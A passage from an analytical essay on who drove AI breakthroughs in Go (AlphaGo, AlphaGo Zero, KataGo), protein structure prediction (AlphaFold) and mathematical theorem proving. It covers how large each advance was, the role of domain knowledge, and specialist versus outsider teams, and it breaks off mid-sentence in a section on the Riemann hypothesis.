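
Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. Fan won two of the five faster, informal games they also played. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1.

### Was it a jump?

Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called the win over Fan a "large, sudden jump in strength". Miles Brundage, who studied progress in AI, was more cautious. In an analysis written before the Lee match, he argued that one should first allow for AlphaGo's hardware and the size of its team, both much larger than any earlier Go program had enjoyed. He pointed to DeepMind's own tests, in which AlphaGo had two seconds for each move:

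| Graphics processors | Ordinary processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2738 |
| 8 | 48 | 2890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2937 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3168 |

With one graphics processor, AlphaGo was about 250 points ahead of Crazy Stone, which ran on 32 ordinary processors and had five seconds a move. With 280 graphics processors, it was over 1,200 points ahead. By this comparison, the extra hardware accounts for about four-fifths of the lead.

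The huge cluster contributed less than that suggests. Adding a second graphics processor raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, while going from 8 to 280 added only 278. Many university laboratories could have afforded a machine with two graphics processors in 2015, and AlphaGo would still have been far ahead of its rivals on it. Training was more expensive because it used 50 graphics processors for about four weeks.

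Brundage's point about staffing is stronger. Facebook had one or two researchers on its Go program, Darkforest, while DeepMind had 15 to 20 on AlphaGo. He also noted that Silver and Huang's knowledge of Go had guided the design. If DeepMind had applied its Atari program to Go unchanged and got the same result, that would have been much better evidence for the power of general methods.

Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank with about 230 rating points, so AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 4.2 ranks on one machine and 5.3 on the 176-processor cluster. Less than a year had passed since the previous record. At Grace's rate of one stone, or one rank, a year, AlphaGo was an estimated three to five years ahead of the trend.

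This estimate may be too high or too low. By January 2016 other programmers were adding neural networks too. Darkforest had gained two or three ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan, one rank above the Zen that AlphaGo had played. Measured against that version, AlphaGo's jump is about a year smaller. But Brundage observed that progress had slowed in the preceding years. If programs had been gaining only half a stone a year, the jump would equal eight to ten years of progress. AlphaGo was probably several years ahead of the trend, but on most assumptions it falls short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

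The advance looks even more gradual over a longer period. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) estimates that programs took over 30 years to get from a human beginner's level to better than the best human, which she dates to 2017. They played at amateur level for most of that time, so few people outside the field noticed their progress until they started beating professionals.

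### What forecasters and Go programmers expected

Google announced that experts had expected a computer to need at least another ten years to beat an elite professional. Coulom, who had done more than almost anyone to improve Go programs, had made a similar prediction to *Wired* in 2014 and was wrong by eight years.

Other people made better forecasts. Hiroshi Yamashita, who also wrote a Go program, extended the trend in 2011 and predicted that computers would overtake humans in four years, which was about one year too early. Early in 2015, Michael Bowling, a games researcher at Alberta, told Brundage it would take five years at most. Another of Brundage's contacts said that game-AI experts who met at about that time agreed that progress could speed up if a company like Google made a concerted effort. Brundage collected these forecasts after AlphaGo's win over Fan, so he may have missed others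 that turned out badly, and nobody had surveyed the field properly.

Yamashita, like Berliner in chess, was an insider who extended a trend line, and both men's forecasts were right to within about a year. Coulom's forecast was reasonable for programs written by one or two people, but he did not allow for a rich company hiring two of his colleagues and giving them a dozen more researchers.

Brundage also made his own forecasts, and early in 2017 he gave a 90% chance that no human would beat AlphaGo that year. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018), he scores this as correct and says it looks easy in retrospect, although Lee's single win had made it less obvious. Overall, his forecasts were only slightly better than chance. He did best where he knew the area or could extend a numerical trend.

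### Removing the human games

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and never saw a human game. It learned by the same kind of self-play that AlphaZero soon used for chess. DeepMind also removed the playouts and the hand-designed inputs, and combined the policy and value networks into one. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. After a longer run, it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017.

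The 100–0 result shows that a program could become far stronger than any human without human examples. But some of the margin came from better network design, so dropping human games does not account for all of it. DeepMind had also adopted a deeper kind of network, which Microsoft researchers had developed for recognising images, and had merged AlphaGo's two networks into one. In DeepMind's tests, each of these changes was worth about 600 Elo points.

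Silver also led this project, and Huang was again on the team. Both were specialists who had put Go knowledge into earlier programs, and they now removed nearly all of it. Like Deng and Yu in speech recognition, they gave up hand-built knowledge despite their long experience in the field.

### KataGo puts some knowledge back

Learning from scratch took a lot of computation. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of the method, used 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks, or 74 processor-years. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, had previously written a champion program for Arimaa, another board game. His paper *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, which surpassed ELF after 19 days on about 27 processors, or 1.4 processor-years, roughly a fiftieth of ELF's total.

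KataGo also starts from random play without human games, but Wu added back some knowledge of Go. He gave the network the number of empty points next to each group, up to three, and marked which stones could be captured in a ladder. He also trained it to predict the final score and which player would own each point at the end. AlphaGo Zero was given only the winner of each game, so it needed many examples to learn which part of the board it had misjudged, whereas KataGo's network received a separate correction for each point.

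Wu removed each improvement in turn and estimated how much longer KataGo would then need to train to reach the same strength:

| Improvement removed | Specific to Go? | Training time (full KataGo = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing quick and thorough searches | No | 1.37 |
| Testing unlikely moves without learning to copy the bad ones | No | 1.25 |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | No | 1.60 |
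| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 |
| Predicting the score and the owner of each point | Yes | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and a few endgame shortcuts | Yes | 1.55 |

The general improvements together cut training time by a factor of about 3.6, and the Go-specific ones by 2.6. The combined factor is about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that several improvements matter more in longer training runs, and that differences in software and equipment explain the rest of the gap. Even predicting ownership illustrates a general idea, since a program for another task might also learn faster by predicting the parts of a result.

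These figures suggest that the value of domain knowledge depends partly on how much computation is available. DeepMind could use 5,000 of Google's chips for AlphaZero and had little reason to reduce computation by a factor of 2.6. Wu had 27 processors, so the same factor was the difference between 19 days and about seven weeks. Sutton would expect such savings to matter less as computers get cheaper, but KataGo still used hand-designed inputs in 2022. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to exploit the weaknesses of KataGo, which was chosen because it was the strongest Go program available to the public.

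### The four questions

| Question | Monte Carlo tree search, 2006–2007 | AlphaGo, 2015–2016 | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | KataGo, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were the lead people insiders? | Mostly not. Coulom came from computer chess, and Kocsis and Szepesvári from machine learning. | Yes. Silver and Huang had spent years on Go programs. | Yes | Partly. Wu had written a program for another board game. |
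| Was the organisation an insider? | Mostly not | No | By then, yes | No |
| Was the method general? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| How much domain knowledge did people build in? | Very little at first, then many patterns | A moderate amount, besides the human games it learned from | Little beyond the rules | Some inputs and training targets |

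## Protein structure prediction: AlphaFold and the field it overtook

After Go, DeepMind took on protein structure prediction, a scientific problem that dozens of university groups were already working on. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Structure prediction means calculating this shape from the sequence, which is the order of the amino acids. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the shapes of about 100,000 proteins were known, compared with billions of sequences.

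DeepMind's program AlphaFold won the field's main contest in 2018, and a redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, won it by a huge margin in 2020. Both programs started from an idea that specialists had developed, and the leader of AlphaFold 2 had spent years modelling proteins. Specialist knowledge therefore contributed to what looks like the clearest victory for outsiders so far.

### A blind test

John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, co-founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994 because methods that did well in published papers tended to fail on other people's proteins. The contest takes place every two years. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, experimenters who have just worked out a structure keep it secret, and the organisers release only the sequence. Teams have several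 weeks to send in predictions, which independent assessors compare with the real structure without knowing who made them.

The usual score is GDT_TS. A computer lays the predicted structure over the real one as closely as possible and measures how far each amino acid is from its true place, in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). Then

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 Å of their true place, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. If 40% are within 1 Å, 65% within 2 Å, 85% within 4 Å and 98% within 8 Å, the score is 72. A random prediction gets about 20, one with roughly the right overall shape gets 50, and a score above 90 means that even the small details are mostly right.

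### What specialists had built by 2018

Simulating the physics of folding takes too much computation, even for proteins of moderate size. Specialists made more progress by studying evolution. Different species have slightly different versions of the same protein, which usually fold into the same shape. Suppose two amino acids that touch have opposite charges, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may no longer fold unless another mutation reverses the other. Positions that touch therefore tend to change together.

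Here is an invented alignment of one short stretch of protein from four species. E stands for a negatively charged amino acid and K for a positively charged one. The other letters stand for uncharged amino acids.

| Species | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | G | E | L | S | K | V |
| B | G | K | L | T | E | V |
| C | G | E | I | T | K | V |
| D | G | K | I | S | E | V |

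Positions 2 and 5 always change together. One way to measure this is *mutual information*:

M = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [p(a,b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))]

Here p(a) is the share of species with amino acid a at one position, p(b) is the share with b at the other, and p(a,b) is the share with both. Positions 2 and 5 show only two combinations, E with K and K with E, each in half the species, so M = 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1. Positions 2 and 3 show all four possible combinations equally often, so M = 0. The alignment suggests that positions 2 and 5 touch, although with only four species the pattern could easily be chance.

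Even with thousands of sequences, this simple measure makes mistakes. If position 2 touches 5 and 5 touches 9, then 2 and 9 will also tend to change together, even though they don't touch. Mohammed AlQuraishi recalls in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that overly simple statistical models failed in the 1990s. From about 2011, Debora Marks, Chris Sander, David Jones and others used better models that separate direct from indirect links. Folding programs could then look for a shape in which the directly linked pairs touched. These methods made CASP scores rise again after ten years of little change.

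In 2016 the group led by Jinbo Xu, a specialist in Chicago, treated the table of links between positions as an image and trained a kind of deep network designed for photographs to turn it into a more accurate map of contacts. AlQuraishi later called this work, rather than AlphaFold, the closest thing the field had to AlexNet. Specialists had therefore adopted a general method from computer vision two years before DeepMind competed.

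### CASP13: one extra contest's worth of progress

AlQuraishi, a computational biologist, entered his own program in the 2018 contest, and it did badly. Shortly before the results came out, Xu published a method that predicted the distances between amino acids instead of just which ones touched. AlQuraishi and some of his colleagues expected it to win. DeepMind had come up with the same idea independently and took it further.

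| Group | What it took from its network | How it built the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Yang Zhang | Which pairs touch | An elaborate folding program, I-TASSER, which also used similar known structures |
| Jinbo Xu | The most likely distance for each pair | A simple existing program |
| DeepMind | The probability of every possible distance | Small steps that lower an energy score |

DeepMind turned the probabilities into an energy for each pair:

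energy = −ln [P(distance in this protein) ÷ P(distance in a typical pair)]

Suppose the network gives an 80% chance that two amino acids are about 6 Å apart, compared with 10% for a typical pair. The energy at 6 Å is then −ln(80/10), or about −2.1. If the network gives 20 Å a 1% chance, also against 10% for a typical pair, the energy there is about +2.3. AlphaFold added up the energies of all the pairs and a conventional physics term, and kept adjusting the chain to lower the total. DeepMind had first tried more complicated ways of folding the chain and found out only halfway through the contest that this simpler method was good enough.

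*Before and after AlphaFold2* gives the official totals for the hardest proteins, which add up how far each team's predictions were above the average. AlphaFold scored 52.8 and the runner-up scored 36.6. AlQuraishi compared the result with progress over the previous few contests. The Zhang group, in second place, had improved about as much as expected in two years, while AlphaFold had improved nearly twice as much, or "two CASPs in one". He put AlphaFold's improvement at 1.8 contests' worth of progress, which by AI Impacts' formula is a jump of 1.8 × 2 − 2 = 1.6 years.

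AlQuraishi guessed that half of AlphaFold's improvement came from a few simple ideas and half from excellent engineering of the network. The ideas were close to what specialists already had. Xu had the distance predictions and Zhang had the better folding program, and AlQuraishi thought the two groups together knew enough to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold. Xu told *Nature* that DeepMind's approach was broadly similar to those of other teams that used AI.

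### The charge against universities and drug companies

AlQuraishi blamed the way academics worked for their failure to combine the pieces. Groups kept their discoveries secret until each CASP was over, so the field shared them only once every two years, while about ten people inside DeepMind could exchange ideas all the time. University laboratories also employed almost no professional software engineers, who were essential for training large networks. He called the result "a serious indictment of academic science", given that researchers "likely numbering in the (low) hundreds" had worked on the problem.

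He was harsher about drug companies. For certain families of proteins, some of them had private collections of structures at least as large as the public one, yet they had done almost no research on prediction methods and let a company with hardly any experience of molecules beat them. He compared this to a drug company entering ImageNet and beating the technology firms, which would be absurd.

The complaint about secrecy is persuasive because Xu and Zhang held complementary pieces. The complaint about drug companies is weaker. AlQuraishi wrote two years later that even AlphaFold 2 would probably not change drug discovery in the short term, since most of the cost comes at later stages. If so, the companies had little commercial reason to work on the problem. He replied that basic research would have helped them attract good machine-learning researchers, which is true but a different argument.

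### CASP14

At the CASP14 contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 and made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. The first AlphaFold had been best for about a third. AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, notes that only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of those proteins were parts of larger complexes, and experimenters had studied the other two with a technique often used on floppy proteins. The targets were harder than in the previous few contests.

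| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Typical score on moderately difficult proteins | About 90 | 75 |
| Median error in the backbone of the chain | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error over all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |

AlphaFold 2 usually placed the backbone to within the width of a carbon atom, about 1.4 Å, excluding the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. Moult said that "in some sense the problem is solved".

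After CASP13, AlQuraishi had expected the field to get overall shapes right by about 2022 and to reach scores above 90 only in the late 2020s. When he heard that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, he assumed it had scored about 80. His mistake is more interesting than Coulom's in Go because he knew DeepMind was in the field and had just studied its method closely, whereas Coulom had not allowed for a rich company joining in. AlQuraishi had warned that people were leaving CASP13 too optimistic, because "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once".

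How big was the jump? The first AlphaFold scored about 60. AlQuraishi's trend line, which included that result, pointed to about 85 in 2022, or 6.25 points a year. On that basis the jump is

(92.4 − 60) ÷ 6.25 − 2 ≈ 3.2 years

At half that rate, which is probably closer to the field's pace before DeepMind arrived, it is 8.4 years. Both figures are crude. They overstate the jump because the 85 was for the hardest proteins and the 92.4 covers easier ones too, but they also understate it because points are harder to gain near the top of the scale. AlQuraishi allowed for that difficulty in his forecast and was also wrong by about eight years. AlphaFold 2 probably falls short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, though perhaps not by much.

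### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind tried to improve the first AlphaFold and got stuck, so it started again. The old network predicted distances, and a separate procedure turned them into a shape. The new one puts out the position of every atom except hydrogen, so training can correct the whole system for errors in the final structure. It works in five steps:

1. Standard programs search public databases for related sequences and line them up, as in the example above. They also look for known structures of similar proteins.
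2. The network keeps two tables, one for the alignment and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids. Earlier methods boiled the alignment down to statistics and threw it away.
3. The tables pass through 48 blocks of layers. In each block the alignment table updates the pair table and the pair table updates the alignment table, mostly by attention, the method that came out of machine translation.
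4. A final part of the network treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and rotates them into place.
5. The result goes back in at the start, and the network refines it three more times.

If amino acid A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A cannot be more than 11 Å from C. A network that fills in each pair separately can easily violate this constraint and describe an impossible shape. AlphaFold 2 therefore updates the pair table's entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C.

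DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. It then used the network to predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins whose structures were unknown, kept the highest-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the real structures. This improved accuracy considerably. The main training run took about a week on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips, and fine-tuning took four more days.

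### How much it knew about proteins

Jumper and colleagues describe their design as one that "incorporates physical and biological knowledge about protein structure". They also say they added few hand-made features. Their experiments help to show which kinds of knowledge mattered:

| Knowledge | How people built it in | What the experiments showed |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Alignments of related sequences | Accuracy falls substantially with fewer than about 30 sequences. Leaving out two large databases, made up mostly of sequences from soil, seawater and the like, cost 6.1 points of GDT_TS. |
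| Geometry | Two kinds of triangle update | Either kind alone gives high accuracy, and both together do better. |
| Chemistry of the chain | A final adjustment with a standard physics program | It removes impossible bonds but does not improve accuracy. |
| Hydrogen bonds, which hold much of the shape together | Not built in | The network learned to form them from examples. |

The most valuable biological knowledge was thus the specialists' old insight that related sequences reveal a protein's shape. The loss of 6.1 points was very uneven, as most proteins' scores hardly changed while a few fell by more than 20 points.

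By contrast, the triangle rule is general geometry that holds for any set of points in space. A mathematician who had never heard of proteins could have supplied it, but seeing that it was worth building into the network took some familiarity with the problem. The network also treats a protein and a rotated copy of it as the same object, a symmetry much like those physicists had cited in arguing against Sutton. Rezende's example of protein folding was a fair one, since AlphaFold 2 combines general learning with domain knowledge, though surprisingly little of that knowledge concerns the forces that make a protein fold.

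### Were they outsiders?

DeepMind had no record in biology when it took up the problem in 2016, but John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, did. According to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Dr. John M. Jumper > CV*, he trained in physics and then spent three years at D. E. Shaw simulating proteins on computers. His doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago, finished in 2017, used machine learning to model how proteins fold and move, and he joined DeepMind within a year of finishing it.

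Jumper has described himself as an "accidental chemist" who knew no chemistry when he started the doctorate. UChicago News' *How an 'accidental chemist' honed his approach at UChicago on the way* also points out that simulating how a protein folds is a separate research area from predicting its final shape. He was new to CASP, but he had spent most of a decade on a neighbouring problem in a laboratory run by protein specialists, which makes him closer to an insider than an outsider. Demis Hassabis, who shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with him, is a much better example of an outsider.

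The other authors had mixed backgrounds. David Silver had led AlphaGo, Oriol Vinyals had worked on Sutskever's translation network, and Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University specialized in searching protein sequences. By 2020 DeepMind had worked on the problem for about four years and had already won CASP once, so "outsider" suits the first AlphaFold better than the second.

DeepMind also relied on public research. *CASP14*, a 2020 blog post by a doctoral student in Oxford's protein informatics group, lists what the company used: the sequence databases, the programs that search and align them, and about 170,000 protein structures, most of them from academic laboratories. The student reckons that taxpayers had spent several orders of magnitude more on these resources than DeepMind had on AlphaFold. The known protein structures were indispensable. Far fewer structures are known for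 RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds, and in 2024 deep learning still predicted them no better than older methods did.

### People, organisation or computers?

AlQuraishi credited AlphaFold's success first to the people who built it and second to the organisation. He thought that a different team, even at DeepMind, would probably have had a different result. DeepMind's researchers were experienced professionals who stayed in the same job for years, with little administrative work and a single goal, while university laboratories depend on students and junior researchers who soon move on and need to build their own reputations. DeepMind listed 18 people as equal first authors on its CASP14 summary, which would make little sense for researchers building university careers.

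Others credited DeepMind's computing power. The Oxford post reports that the Baker and Zhang groups, the leading academic teams, each trained on about four graphics processors for a couple of weeks. It equates DeepMind's chips to between 100 and 200 graphics processors, or 25 to 50 times as many. Repeating the final training run would have cost at most $200,000 by its estimate, which a good laboratory could have afforded. The experiments leading up to that run probably cost several million dollars, more than a laboratory could afford. DeepMind's hardware also let it test in hours an idea that would have taken the Baker group a month.

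Microsoft and the Chinese technology company Tencent also entered CASP14. Both could have afforded DeepMind's hardware, but neither came close to its result. They may have committed less hardware than DeepMind did, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that being a rich technology company with machine-learning experts was not enough.

The work of academic groups also suggests that ideas mattered more than hardware. Before CASP14, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington and its collaborators had already outperformed the first AlphaFold with a smaller network, trRosetta. In July 2021, on the day DeepMind published its full method, the Baker laboratory published RoseTTAFold, which borrowed ideas from DeepMind's short presentation at the contest. It was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much better than any other method, and it ran on an academic group's hardware.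 DeepMind probably found the design first because it had the computing power to run many failed experiments, but others needed far less computing power once they knew roughly what worked.

AlQuraishi's explanation is harder to test, because nobody can rerun the project with other people. It does fit AlphaGo, where DeepMind also put a few people who knew Go into a larger team of engineers and neural-network researchers with one clear target.

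### After AlphaFold 2

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in 2021, and specialists soon built on it. AlQuraishi's group helped lead OpenFold, an open reproduction that anyone could retrain. In 2024 DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and possible drugs. It has less geometry built in. Its designers used a more ordinary network and trained it on randomly rotated structures, instead of using one that treats rotated copies as identical.

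Apple went further in 2025 with SimpleFold, which uses standard Transformer layers, without triangle updates or alignments, and came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. This is weaker support for Sutton than it seems, because SimpleFold learned from millions of structures predicted by earlier programs as well as from real ones. Like Stockfish's first neural networks, it indirectly picked up some of the knowledge that people had built into its predecessors.

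Researchers have begun to test general AI models on the problem too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Tong Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents could predict structures within a time limit. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without it. They were also barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts.

### Who leads in 2026

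Predictions of single protein structures have little room left to improve. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that accuracy barely rose between the 2022 and 2024 contests, probably because most predictions already agree with experiments as closely as the experiments allow. The highest-scoring entry in 2024 was Yang-Server, from the group of Jianyi Yang, who had once worked in Zhang's laboratory. It scored slightly higher than AlphaFold 3, but it used AlphaFold's methods and owed its lead mainly to better alignments. For proteins, AlphaFold 3 is only a modest improvement on AlphaFold 2. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found it slightly better on complexes of several proteins, but the difference disappeared when researchers generated a very large number of predictions with AlphaFold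 2.

Protein complexes are still difficult to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy. Most groups used some version of AlphaFold, and the best did significantly better than its standard settings by choosing the inputs carefully and sampling many structures. The strongest group on antibodies attached to their targets, one of the hardest kinds of complex, combined AlphaFold with an older, physics-based method for fitting molecules together. Specialists' knowledge improved predictions again, but as an addition to DeepMind's program.

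Early reports from the 2026 contest follow the same pattern. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a story for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that Zheng Wei of Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin won several first places, including the overall scores for single proteins and for complexes. Zheng is another former member of Zhang's laboratory. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best structure. The news came from the supercomputing centre, which has an interest in the result, but the contest is blind and the assessors are independent.

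DeepMind has moved on from protein structure prediction, as it did from chess. Randolph (2026) reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the company has dissolved the group and that some members have gone to other Google projects or to Isomorphic Labs. Jumper announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic. Moult was not surprised by the breakup, since DeepMind had chosen the problem as a clean test of its abilities and had passed.

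The strongest system for designing drugs may now be a private one. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a successor to AlphaFold 3 that, in the company's own tests, was more than twice as accurate at predicting how drug-like molecules bind to unfamiliar proteins. For antibodies, it made 2.3 times as many highly accurate predictions as AlphaFold 3 and almost 20 times as many as Boltz-2, a leading open model. The company raised $5 billion in November (Taylor, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*). University specialists lead the public contest, and the newcomers of 2018 are hardly outsiders any more, having become a well-funded specialist company.

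### The four questions

| Question | Co-evolution and Xu's networks, 2011–2016 | AlphaFold, 2018 | AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Leading CASP entries, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were the lead people insiders? | Yes | Mostly not | Jumper nearly was. Hassabis was not. | Yes |
| Was the organisation an insider? | Yes | No | Only just, after about four years | Yes, mostly university groups |
| Was the method general? | The networks were. The use of alignments was not. | Partly | Partly. Attention was general, but the design was specific to molecules. | Partly |
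| How much domain knowledge did people build in? | A great deal | A great deal | A moderate amount: alignments, geometry and a little chemistry | What AlphaFold has, plus carefully chosen alignments and sometimes physics |

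## Mathematics since 2024: specialised provers and general-purpose models

In July 2024 DeepMind programs built specially for mathematics came within a point of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. A year later general language models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal standard, and in November 2026 a number theorist working with another general model proved the Riemann hypothesis. Specialised systems kept improving too, and the longest computer-checked proof so far came from Axiom Math, a company that works only on mathematics.

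### What a computer can check

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps readers can fill in. A *formal proof* includes every step. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer checks such a proof down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

If a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n), which most readers would accept as proof that two even numbers add up to an even number. In the programming language Lean, the author must also define "even", state that m and n are whole numbers and cite the rule that lets the 2 move outside the bracket. A small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects the proof. Volunteers have built Mathlib, a library of definitions and proved theorems that new proofs can use.

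The kernel is as useful for machine learning as the rules of chess were for AlphaZero. It reliably checks every attempt at a proof, so a program can learn from millions of its own attempts. Proofs in English have no comparable checker, so formal systems seemed to have a large advantage.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

DeepMind announced AlphaGeometry in January 2024. It pairs a language model with a deduction program that applies the rules of geometry. If the program can derive nothing new and still has no proof, the language model adds a point or a line to the diagram. Suppose triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The language model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three matching sides, so their angles match too.

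Trieu Trinh, Thang Luong and their colleagues trained AlphaGeometry's language model without human proofs. A computer drew random diagrams, the deduction program found true statements about them, and the team traced each statement back to see which extra points its proof needed. This produced about 100 million training examples. In DeepMind's test, AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad geometry problems, while the best earlier program solved 10.

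AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to Lean, with what remains to be proved as the board position and each proof step as a move. DeepMind first used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements in Lean, including many variations of the same problems. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each statement and trained its network on every success. For very hard problems, it also generated variants and trained on those.

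The 2024 Olympiad had six problems worth seven points each. After people had translated them into formal language, AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five contestants fully solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither program solved the two problems in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

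The leaders of this work came from outside mathematics. Thomas Hubert, who co-led AlphaProof, had worked on AlphaZero, and Luong was known for research on neural machine translation. But they built systems specific to mathematics, and AlphaGeometry could do only geometry.

### Gold in ordinary language

In July 2025, general models from OpenAI and DeepMind each scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for gold. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contestants' time limit.

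| System | Year | Worked in | Problems fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | Formal languages | 4 of 6 |
| OpenAI's experimental model | 2025 | English | 5 of 6 |
| DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | English | 5 of 6 |
| Harmonic's Aristotle | 2025 | Lean, with a separate geometry program | 5 of 6 |
| ByteDance's Seed-Prover, in three days | 2025 | Lean, with a separate geometry program | 4 of 6 |

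The Olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Alexander Wei led OpenAI's small team, which included Noam Brown, best known for programs that play poker. Wei credited general reinforcement learning and extra computation while answering, and said the team had used no method designed for the task.

Neither company was new to the problem, however. OpenAI had trained a prover on Olympiad problems in Lean in 2022, before it concentrated on general models. At DeepMind, Luong was in charge of both the specialised geometry program and the general model that made it unnecessary. DeepMind also gave Gemini domain knowledge in the form of good solutions and general tips on Olympiad problems, though anyone who coaches students could have supplied these.

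Specialised provers kept pace with general models in what they could solve. The start-up Harmonic matched the general models' five problems with Aristotle, which it released in October 2025, according to Lean FRO, which develops Lean. In December, Axiom entered AxiomProver in the Putnam, a very hard contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. It solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the contest and the other 4 over the next few days, all in Lean. Zhao (2026), in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, quotes the company as saying that a geometry engine was "not a must-have". Specialised systems were thus losing some of their specialised parts.

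### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In 2026 language models began to solve large numbers of open problems, unlike contest problems, which have known solutions. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the change to May, when OpenAI settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

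On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that month that the manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made progress on roughly one in eleven. No mathematician could have tried that many problems, although the rate would be poor for one who had chosen a problem carefully.

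About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from Kevin Buzzard's Lean project at Imperial College London, points out that some of this code covers less than the manuscript does. For about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code does not even state the main result. One manuscript proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

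This case is the strongest evidence in the record against the view that a new result needs an insider to guide the work. After picking each problem, people gave the model one prompt and almost no mathematical direction. AxiomProver had done something similar on a smaller scale. Harvey (2026), in *Axiom.AI Just Solved a Math Problem No Human Could Crack*, reports that for Fel's conjecture Axiom's staff supplied a plain-language description of the problem, a one-line instruction to state and prove it, and a note of which version of the checker to use. By May, journals had accepted five of the company's proofs, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Mathematicians wrote the accompanying explanations.

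### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

extended to complex numbers. Apart from some zeros that are easy to find, the hypothesis states, every s for which ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½, so these zeros all lie on one line. This controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below x, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never wrong by more than

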